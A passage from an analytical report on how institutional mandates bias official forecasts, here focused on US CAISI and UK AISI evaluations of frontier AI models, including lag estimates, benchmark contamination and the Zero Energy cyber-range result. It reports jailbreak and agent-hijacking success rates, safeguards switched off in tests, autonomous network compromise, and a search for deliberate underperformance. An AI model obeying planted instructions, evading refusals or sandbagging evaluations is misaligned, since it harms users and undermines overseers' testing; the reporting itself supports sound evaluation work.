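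Japanese companies did later dominate the fax industry, and they evidently read the surveys. In one poll, 59 percent of 247 firms rated the results very important and useful. But Japan also opened its telephone network to fax machines around that time, and Japanese writing, with its thousands of characters, is much easier to send as an image than by telex. The ministries may have backed a technology that would have succeeded anyway.

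One can put a limit on the effect. Let f be the forecast, y the outcome, and b what would have happened without the forecast. The forecast then brought about this share of the change it promised:

k = (y − b) / (f − b)

If k is 1, the forecast made itself entirely true, and if k is 0, it had no effect. Nobody can observe b, the capacity that would have existed without the forecast, but when a forecast is too high, k is largest when b is smallest. Even on the absurd assumption that America would have had no nuclear power in 2000 without the AEC's forecast of 850 GW, the actual capacity of 97 GW gives a k of 97 ÷ 850, or 0.11. The forecast therefore brought about at most about a ninth of the capacity it predicted. It may well have encouraged companies to order reactors, but ordering a reactor did not guarantee that it would be finished, and the companies and their customers lost billions of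 dollars on plants that were abandoned.

The same calculation gives a more favorable result for the EU. If Europe's share would have stayed at 9.8 percent without the target, and reaches 11.7 percent with it, k is 1.9 ÷ 10.2, or 0.19. The Commission could fairly argue that the share would have shrunk without the target. If it would have fallen to 8 percent, k rises to 0.31. An effect of that size may have made the target and its subsidies worthwhile, but an investor who had planned on 20 percent would have planned for a European industry 70 percent larger than the Commission expects.

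The argument for publishing optimistic forecasts is better understood as an argument for setting targets, funding them and labelling them as targets. A government can announce a target of 20 percent and pay companies to build factories, and publish its forecast of 11.7 percent on the same day. Some investors would be less enthusiastic if they saw both figures, but these are the investors who would have mistaken the target for a forecast, invested because of it, and lost money when it was missed.

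## American government evaluations of frontier AI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models for the American government. It mostly measures models that already exist, so its figures can be checked sooner than the Atomic Energy Commission's, which took decades to check. CAISI's measurements can still be biased, and its mandate has changed so much since 2023 that critics can make a case for bias in either direction.

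### From safety institute to industry contact

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institute's job was to test models and write guidelines, and leading AI companies had promised to share details of their models voluntarily. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary in the second Trump administration, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 NIST press release, CAISI is industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and best practice. NIST also calls it a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI.

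The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI another task: to study the leading Chinese models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of them "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes this wording in a letter to Lutnick. NIST describes the task more broadly, as covering the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the spread of foreign AI, the state of international competition and security weaknesses in adversaries' models.

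CAISI therefore both promotes American AI and warns about Chinese AI. Much of the argument about its work concerns the capability lag, which is how many months ago the leading models reached a trailing model's current level. A promoter of American AI would be expected to overstate China's lag, and an office that warns about Chinese AI to understate it. The two roles encourage the same bias only on security flaws and propaganda, where a bad report on a Chinese model serves both. Most critics suspect the promoter's bias, so the error to check for is an overestimate of the lag.

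The mandate could influence an evaluation through the choice of models, the choice of tests, the scoring or the announcement of results.

CAISI's mandate has clearly influenced which models it assesses. Since it was renamed in 2025, CAISI has published six assessments of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. NIST's list of the office's publications includes no assessment devoted to an American model, though the assessments of Chinese models use American ones for comparison. Under its old name, the office and its British counterpart published a test they had run on an American model before its release.

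Access may explain part of this difference. The Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so CAISI needs no permission to test them. It does need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American model, and a harsh public report could put that cooperation at risk. But some American models are open-weight too, and CAISI has used those only for comparison. Even if every published figure is right, the reports describe Chinese models' weaknesses in detail and American models' weaknesses only briefly.

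### The DeepSeek findings and the Secretary's statement

CAISI's first large evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's press release opened with Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI found that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every test, with the largest gap in software engineering and cyberattack tasks. One American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material it was working with, an attack known as agent hijacking. The same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used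 a common jailbreak, wording that gets around a model's refusals, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December, included scores for most of the same models. For each test, the table shows the scores of DeepSeek V3.1, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, and the better of the two leading American models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

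| Test | Best leading US model | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cyberattack) | 73.5% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| CVE-Bench (cyberattack) | 66.7% | 36.7% | 42.2% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 66.7% | 54.8% | 42.6% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9% | 77.6% | 72.9% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8% | 86.2% | 82.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9% | 79.3% | 71.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 90.2% | 89.0% | 85.5% |
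| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7% | 82.2% | 77.7% |

"Trailing far behind" fits the cyberattack scores, where V3.1 was 30 to 34 percentage points behind, but not the general knowledge scores, where the gap was 1 to 6 points. V3.1 also beat the American open-weight model on six of the eight tests, so a company choosing between models it could run on its own computers would not have found American AI dominant. Because CAISI had tested only DeepSeek's models, it had no evidence about foreign AI in general.

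Readers adopted the Secretary's account of the report. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, the report could help members of Congress who want to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and Representative Darin LaHood, a Republican, said he hoped it would win more bipartisan support for a bill to do so and for later bans on harmful foreign AI. The mandate most visibly affected the announcement, which politicians above CAISI controlled. Fixed scoring rules, which seemed to limit bias among Murrie's forensic experts, don't constrain whoever describes the scores to the public.

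CAISI published its Kimi K2 Thinking results three months later in a much drier style, and some of them serve neither part of its mandate. Kimi scored 93.1 percent on one mathematics test, ahead of every American model in the comparison. Its answers matched about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, so American users would rarely notice them. CAISI also reported that few people were using the model, which it would probably have left out if it were trying to alarm readers. A month after release, Kimi had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point.

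### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the scoring model

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is an example of test selection and scoring in practice. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the most capable American models at the time. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months.

CAISI combined its tests with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Exam boards use it to estimate pupils' abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time, so that a pupil who answers hard questions gets more credit than one who answers easy ones. CAISI treats each AI model as a pupil and each benchmark task as a question. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the model solves the task with probability

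p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The probability p that a model succeeds at a task is the logistic function of the model's ability, θᵢ, minus the task's difficulty, δⱼ. When the two are equal, the model has a 50 percent chance. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, so the ratio depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI's method therefore assumes that a stronger model's odds of success exceed a weaker model's by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

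CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 999, V4 a score of 800 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini a score of 749. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore have a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, and about a 61 percent chance where V4 has a 10 percent chance.

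CAISI estimated V4's lag by finding when American models had reached the same level. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The American frontier rose by roughly 55 points a month on average between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so CAISI's margin of error for V4, 28 points either way, equals about two weeks of progress. V4 would need about 200 more points to match Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek claimed it did. The choice of tests therefore affects the lag far more than the margin of error suggests, because the margin covers only chance variation on the tests CAISI used.

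V4's lag also depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. It gave equal weight to five fields (cyberattack, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to the tests within each field. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, was the only abstract reasoning test, so it counted as much as three mathematics tests combined. V4 scored 46 percent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent, while their mathematics scores were nearly identical. A different but equally reasonable weighting would have shortened the lag.

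### Contaminated tests or a slanted choice

V4 trails by different amounts on different tests. The table gives the odds ratio for each test, which is GPT-5.5's odds of success divided by the other model's. On SWE-Bench Verified, for instance, GPT-5.5's 81 percent success rate means odds of 4.3 to 1 and V4's 74 percent means odds of 2.8 to 1, so the ratio is 1.5.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | V4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Odds ratio, GPT-5.5 to V4 | Odds ratio, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 mini |
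|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 74% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 73% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% | 87% | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 46% | no score | 4.4 | – |
| PortBench (private) | 78% | 44% | 41% | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 32% | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The mathematics tests are too easy to help compare the models. GPT-5.5 and V4 both scored 96 percent on one, and GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly on another, which makes the ratio infinite. On the third, the ratio of 4.1 comes from a difference of about two questions out of 58.

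The gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 is small on three tests that anyone can download and large on two that CAISI calls held-out benchmarks. The questions on held-out benchmarks are kept private so that models can't train on them. One of the two is PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The other uses ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from a set that its makers have shown only to a few third parties.

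DeepSeek may have trained V4 on public test questions or very similar material, in which case V4's public scores would overstate its ability and the private tests would be more accurate. Alternatively, CAISI may have chosen tests on which Chinese models do badly.

CAISI has some good evidence against the charge that it slanted its choices. It states that it committed to its full set of tests in advance and did not select them by their results. It also reported that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. This reversed one of the main findings Lutnick's department had announced in September, and an office trying to make Chinese AI look bad had many opportunities to avoid it. GPT-5.4 mini was a fair reference model, since it was the only one left after CAISI excluded American models that did significantly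 worse on public tests or cost significantly more.

*GLM-5.3*, an Interconnects newsletter article about a later Chinese model, gives a motive for contamination. Z.ai's scores on public benchmarks directly affect its share price, and the company probably cares about them slightly more than OpenAI or Anthropic does. But the article also says that many companies tune their models to public tests, and many buy training data for benchmarks they are behind on. If American companies do this too, contamination inflates both sides' scores, and only the difference in inflation distorts the measured lag.

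Committing to tests in advance stops an evaluator from dropping a test after seeing V4's score, but the evaluator can still pick tests in fields where earlier Chinese models did badly. CAISI had known since September that DeepSeek's largest gaps were in cyberattack and software engineering, and PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI developed itself, are in those fields. There are innocent reasons for this choice, since a government has obvious grounds to care about cyberattacks. But CAISI did select by result when it presented the findings. One chart sets DeepSeek's chosen tests, on which V4 looks level with American models, beside the tests from CAISI's set on which V4 lags.

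The last column of the odds-ratio table shows that GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, scores the same as V4 or slightly lower on every test for which it has a score, public or private. Like V4, it trails GPT-5.5 by small gaps on public tests and large gaps elsewhere. GPT-5.4 mini may be about as contaminated as V4, but a simpler explanation for much of the pattern may be that some tests separate strong models from weaker ones better than others do.

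The second possibility is easy to reproduce with the scoring model. If half of a test's tasks are easy ones that V4 solves 99 percent of the time, and half are very hard ones that it solves 2 percent of the time, V4 would score about 51 percent. A model with 14 times V4's odds on every task would solve nearly all the easy tasks and 22 percent of the hard ones, and score 61 percent. The odds ratio for the whole test would be only 1.5, about the same as on SWE-Bench Verified. A test can therefore understate a large difference in ability, even without cheating, if most of its tasks are too easy or too hard to separate the models.

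CTF-Archive-Diamond also fits the contamination reading badly. It has the largest gap, but CAISI built it from public hacking challenges on a platform run by Arizona State University, so a developer could have trained on them. V4's score on it is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used the scoring model to fill in the rest. The largest ratio in the table therefore depends on the scoring model being right.

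In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) added a comparison that complicates both readings. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 5.0 times GLM-5.2's on the private PortBench but only 1.4 times on the public SWE-Bench Verified, the familiar pattern. Claude Opus 4.8's odds, however, were 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. Opus 4.8 also beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified but lost to it by 17 points on PortBench. If public and private tests can rank two American models in opposite orders, a gap between a Chinese model's public and private scores doesn't prove contamination.

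One weakness of private tests is that outsiders can't inspect them. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but sent its tests to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so if any developer could have learned from the private questions, it would be an American one. There's no sign that any did, and companies can agree not to keep such data, but it is more certain that the tests were held out from Chinese developers than from American ones.

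On balance the evidence favours CAISI. The office committed to its tests in advance and published the cost result, and both facts count against the view that it chose tests to slant its findings. Contamination probably explains some of the difference between public and private scores, and differences in the tests' difficulty probably explain more of it than CAISI's account suggests. This does not establish that the eight-month figure is right, because the figure depends on one set of tests and one way of weighting them.

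### Settings that widen the gap

Smaller scoring choices in the GLM-5.2 report also affect the comparison. CAISI tested the capabilities of the leading American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores, but tested their safeguards on the public versions, which have them switched on. It ran the Chinese models without extra safeguards in both tests, because that is how they would run on a user's own computer. These choices are defensible, but they make the American models look better.

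Evaluators should switch safeguards off to compare how advanced different countries' laboratories are, but leave them on to learn which model would most help a hacker today, since hackers usually have to use the public version. With safeguards on, the American lead in usable capability might shrink. CAISI states the settings in an appendix, but someone who reads only the summary could mistake one comparison for the other.

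Other choices helped the Chinese developer. CAISI used a custom prompt that Z.ai supplied for the mathematics tests, without which GLM-5.2's scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower. It also reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to check that it had set the model up correctly, as it had done on one benchmark for V4. It reported that GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly available hijacking attack it tried, in sharp contrast to the September findings on DeepSeek. If CAISI were strongly biased towards unfavorable findings about the security of Chinese models, that bias should have shown up here.

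### How many months behind

CAISI's estimate of the American lead fell from eight months in May 2026 to about six in July. It found GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cyberattack capability, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months. A promotional bias would be expected to produce the opposite trend. Part of the change may come from the tests, since the July report left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done very badly. But an office trying to make the lag look long would have had reason to keep that test.

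Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, provides the best outside comparison. It combines many test results into a single index of capability. It calculated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In a separate analysis, it found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months since January 2026.

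| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the US frontier, on tests in five fields | 8 |
| DeepSeek's own tests, according to CAISI | V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with the US frontier, on tests in four fields | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with the US frontier, on cyberattack tests | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Leading Chinese with leading US models, average since 2023 | 7 |
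| Epoch AI | Leading open-weight with leading closed models of any country, average since January 2026 | 4 |

Epoch AI's two figures are compatible. One covers three years and sorts models by country, while the other covers a few months of 2026 and sorts them by whether anyone can download them. CAISI's figure of eight months for V4 is one month above the three-year average, within the normal range. It is twice the 2026 average for open-weight models, which is the closer comparison because V4 is open-weight. That average includes other models, though, and V4 may have been behind the best of them.

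A small difference in score can also change the estimated lag by several months. In Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's main models hardly improved in the autumn of 2025. GPT-5, released in August, scores 150.0, and GPT-5.1, released in November, scores 149.7. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then reached 153.5 in mid-November. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released in early April 2026, scores 149.9, about the same as GPT-5, so its lag is eight months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released two weeks later, scores 151.6. The first American model in the index to score higher is Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag for Kimi K2.6 is five months. The two Chinese models differ by 1.7 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. The range of plausible scores for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4, below GPT-5, to 159.3, above GPT-5.5.

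The same data can also support different headlines. Epoch AI notes that open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points in 2026, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, yet the average lag was four months, because much of the frontier's progress came late in that period. An agency could truthfully announce that open models were four months behind, or that they trailed by as much as OpenAI had gained in eight months. Khanna wrote that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind, a figure near the low end. As a critic of the administration calling for more attention to Chinese AI, he had a reason to prefer a small number.

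In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyberattack skills. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it six and seven times. The institutes warned that Kimi K3's overall cyberattack score was less certain than other models' scores because it rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

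ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks, and its scores can vary with the setup. CAISI's own report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent, with a margin of error under one point. The joint assessment, published within weeks, gave it 24 percent. The difference is larger than the stated margin, even though the two government offices share a scoring procedure.

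A joint result is a modest safeguard against bias from an agency's mandate. British officials have little reason to overstate the American lead, and they endorsed the finding that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the American frontier. But the two offices worked as partners from the start, so readers can't tell from the report what either would have concluded alone.

### Publication and reporting in 2026

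During 2026, the main concern about CAISI shifted from the content of its reports to limits on what it could publish. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for the government to review the most powerful models before release. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, there was a fight inside the White House over who should review the models and how much the public should see. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, also objected, asking the administration in a letter to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Sen. Budd's office, 2026).

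Despite the halt, CAISI has continued to publish assessments of Chinese models and general guidance. It completed its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and published it that month, and the Kimi K3 report followed within days. NIST's list also includes draft guidance on testing and an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt when it reported in November that the office had "stopped publishing its research". If the pause applied mainly to American models, it has prolonged the existing imbalance in CAISI's publications. Readers can't tell whether the missing reports were favourable, and the public had the same problem when the Atomic Energy Commission withheld its 1965 accident estimates.

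The Action Plan asked for evaluations of propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and CAISI included them in 2025, but the GLM-5.2 report has no censorship test. In August, Khanna asked Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing such results and whether it would test for them in future. An office following its written mandate, or simply trying to make Chinese models look bad, would have kept the test. An instruction from above, a staff shortage or a decision to concentrate on cyberattacks could each explain the change better than the mandate does.

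CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that observers attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. It also reports that in May the Commerce Department took down a web page describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting director since. These events resemble the pressure on intelligence analysts in 2025 more than a change of mandate, because they are decisions by particular officials. But each new director would have seen what happened to the last, and might be cautious about publishing anything unwelcome.

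The rules for reviewing American models are secret too. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News (2026) reported in September that it had still not released it. By then, five Democratic senators had complained in a letter about opaque standards for judging whether a model threatens national security, according to Sen. Warner's office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). In September the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, but by November it had declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the framework, nobody outside the government can check whether it holds American and Chinese models, or different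 American companies, to the same standard.

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published on 8 November, said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology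 industry.

If the report is right, the arrangement gives CAISI a new superior without changing its written task. The danger is that staff will report what they think their superior believes, as in Prendergast's model of "yes men", and this White House has stated its beliefs about American AI plainly. When the Associated Press asked about the office, the White House replied that Trump would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI". An informal line of reporting is also harder to examine than a formal one, because it may leave no written orders.

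Others argue that being close to the president could give the office more prominence and perhaps more money. The office needs more money, as its $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more funds and support. The argument has some merit, because a small office that few officials listen to can publish unbiased reports with no effect. A larger one could also afford to run more tests and estimate fewer scores from a sample of tasks.

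More funding for CAISI would come from the people with the strongest interest in its results. Allison's account of the US Air Force suggests that an agency whose budget depends on a programme learns to defend it, and CAISI's would be the president's promise of American leadership. OpenAI's support raises a similar question because CAISI tests its models, though the company may simply want a capable government tester. The Associated Press pointed out that in car safety the government crashes the cars, publishes the results and sets the standards. CAISI could run more and better tests with more funding, but the public would benefit only if the White House let it publish its findings on American models.

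## AI assessments by other governments and international bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's partner in the Kimi K3 test, is not responsible for promoting American industry. Its mission, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, so one would expect it to overstate what dangerous models can do. Other bodies assess the same technology for a regulator, a ruling party or some thirty countries. Comparing all these assessments gives a rough idea of how much an institution's mandate affects its findings.

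### AISI's remit and its change of name

The British government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the science and technology department, which funds it with about £66 million a year. The institute cannot force companies to submit their models, so it depends on them for access, which they sometimes grant before release. The department is also responsible for attracting AI investment to Britain, which gives it an interest in promoting the industry.

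In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. In a letter to a parliamentary committee (UK Parliament, 2025), he wrote that the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported criticism of the narrower scope from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society.

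Outsiders can compare the subjects the institute studied before and after its mandate changed, but they have few earlier results to compare. Until December 2025 it had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Trends Report came out ten months after the renaming and still had sections on emotional dependence on chatbots and on political persuasion, so the change narrowed the remit less in practice than Kyle's letter implied.

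### Trend estimates that were too low

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the Trends Report, which covers two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems, as a way to cut through hype. However, some of the factsheet's wording makes the models sound more impressive than their scores do. For example, it says models exceed experts with PhDs by up to 60 percent on open-ended biology questions. The experts scored 38 percent, so a model that did 60 percent better scored about 61 percent.

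Other findings were reassuring. In one experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot were about as well informed afterward as people who used ordinary internet search. AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that deliberately underperformed without being told to. It found none, though it warned that its method could miss them. An office trying to alarm its readers would probably not have featured these results.

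The report names no models or companies. AISI says it wanted to show trends rather than rank developers, but an office that relies on companies for access would also have a reason to spare them embarrassment. AISI has since named the models in its main cyber reports.

AISI's estimates of how fast models are improving at cyberattacks provide the clearest evidence on the direction of its errors. It measures this by time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. Over a year, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the November rate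 and 5.9 at the February rate, so anyone who had planned a year ahead on the November figure would have expected less than half the progress that the February figure implied.

AISI underestimated the pace of progress, whereas a warning agency would be expected to overestimate it. Its method explains the error better than its mandate does, since AISI extended a past trend while progress was speeding up, as energy agencies did with solar power. The estimates also depend on their starting dates. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the Trends Report's eight-month doubling time is based on data going back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. Starting when progress sped up produces a steeper trend, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend too.

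These revisions don't show a lasting bias towards low estimates, since a single acceleration could have caused all of them. AISI also measures both the trend and the outcome, as the IEA and OPEC do with oil demand, so comparing the two would not reveal an exaggeration built into its tests.

### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network, in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The designers had planted a weakness for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find its own route through a network whose security design had been reviewed by specialists.

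*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the cyber range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

When a range counts only complete attacks, a moderate gain in reliability can help explain a sudden move from no successes to nothing but successes. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an attack needs 20 steps in a row and allows no second tries. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will finish about 1 percent of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish 82 percent. AISI's forecasters could therefore have been surprised without having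 been complacent.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, found a smaller jump between the same two models on tasks graded by difficulty. The success rate on easy tasks rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and the rate on hard tasks rose from 17 to 39 percent. Neither model solved any tasks at the hardest level, Elite. These results support AISI's finding of a large advance, but GPT-6 Astra still failed at many difficult tasks.

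Three conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack on a company. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated security controls but no staff monitoring it or responding to attacks. A setup error also meant the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), they in effect started with an intruder's foothold in the network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

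Other conditions may have held the models back. The models had no internet access, and AISI did not try to find the most they could do with unlimited time and effort. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left the models fewer ways in but less to search. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That describes the models' abilities, but their success rate against a real company could be lower, because a real company may have people trying to stop them.

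Twelve successes in twelve runs also leave the model's true success rate uncertain. A model that succeeds only 78 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve. The larger uncertainty is that all the runs took place on one network, and more runs there cannot show what share of other networks the model could break into.

### Why a test of the most a model can do is useful

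Defence planners need to know what a capable attacker could do, including one who gets around safeguards. AISI reports that it has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. Safeguards also offer little protection on open-weight models, since anyone who downloads a model can remove them. In 2026 AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability. If that lag held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps. Even so, results from tests without safeguards give defenders an early idea of what they will face once attackers can use similarly capable models without safeguards.

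A forecast of harm needs much more. In simplified form:

successful attacks = attempts × share of attempts that use a capable, unrestricted model × success rate against defended networks

Zero Energy addresses only the last factor, and only for a network with no active defenders. It gives no information on how many criminals or governments will try, or how many will obtain such a model. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported that, as of September 2026, software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. That is a reason not to guess at the missing factors.

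Some readers dismiss the test because the public version of the model has safeguards, forgetting how quickly unrestricted models catch up. Others exaggerate it. Headlines used the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, but the median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours. Thesis9 also criticised coverage that compared the model's five hours with the five months AISI spent building the test. Building a test is a different task from passing it, and no human attackers took part.

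### Official forecasts of harm

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is the body that forecasts harm, and it also reviewed Zero Energy's design. On the day AISI announced the result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, telling organisations that the progress of frontier models had changed the risks for all of them.

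The NCSC's assessments use a probability yardstick shared by British intelligence analysts, in which "likely" means 55 to 75 percent and "almost certain" means at least 95 percent. In an assessment of the period up to 2027, the NCSC judged it almost certain that AI would make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and so make threats more frequent and intense. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC's chief executive has since judged that by 2028 attackers will likely be using AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale.

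These forecasts are easier to score than most threat warnings because they state probabilities, but "more intense" and "at scale" are too vague for outside experts to agree on whether they came true. Some of the evidence is also secret. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* says that its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources.

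The NCSC also dropped qualifications when it addressed the public. The headline of its November 2026 announcement *Cyber chief* described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", without the word "likely".

### Thirty countries and a European regulator

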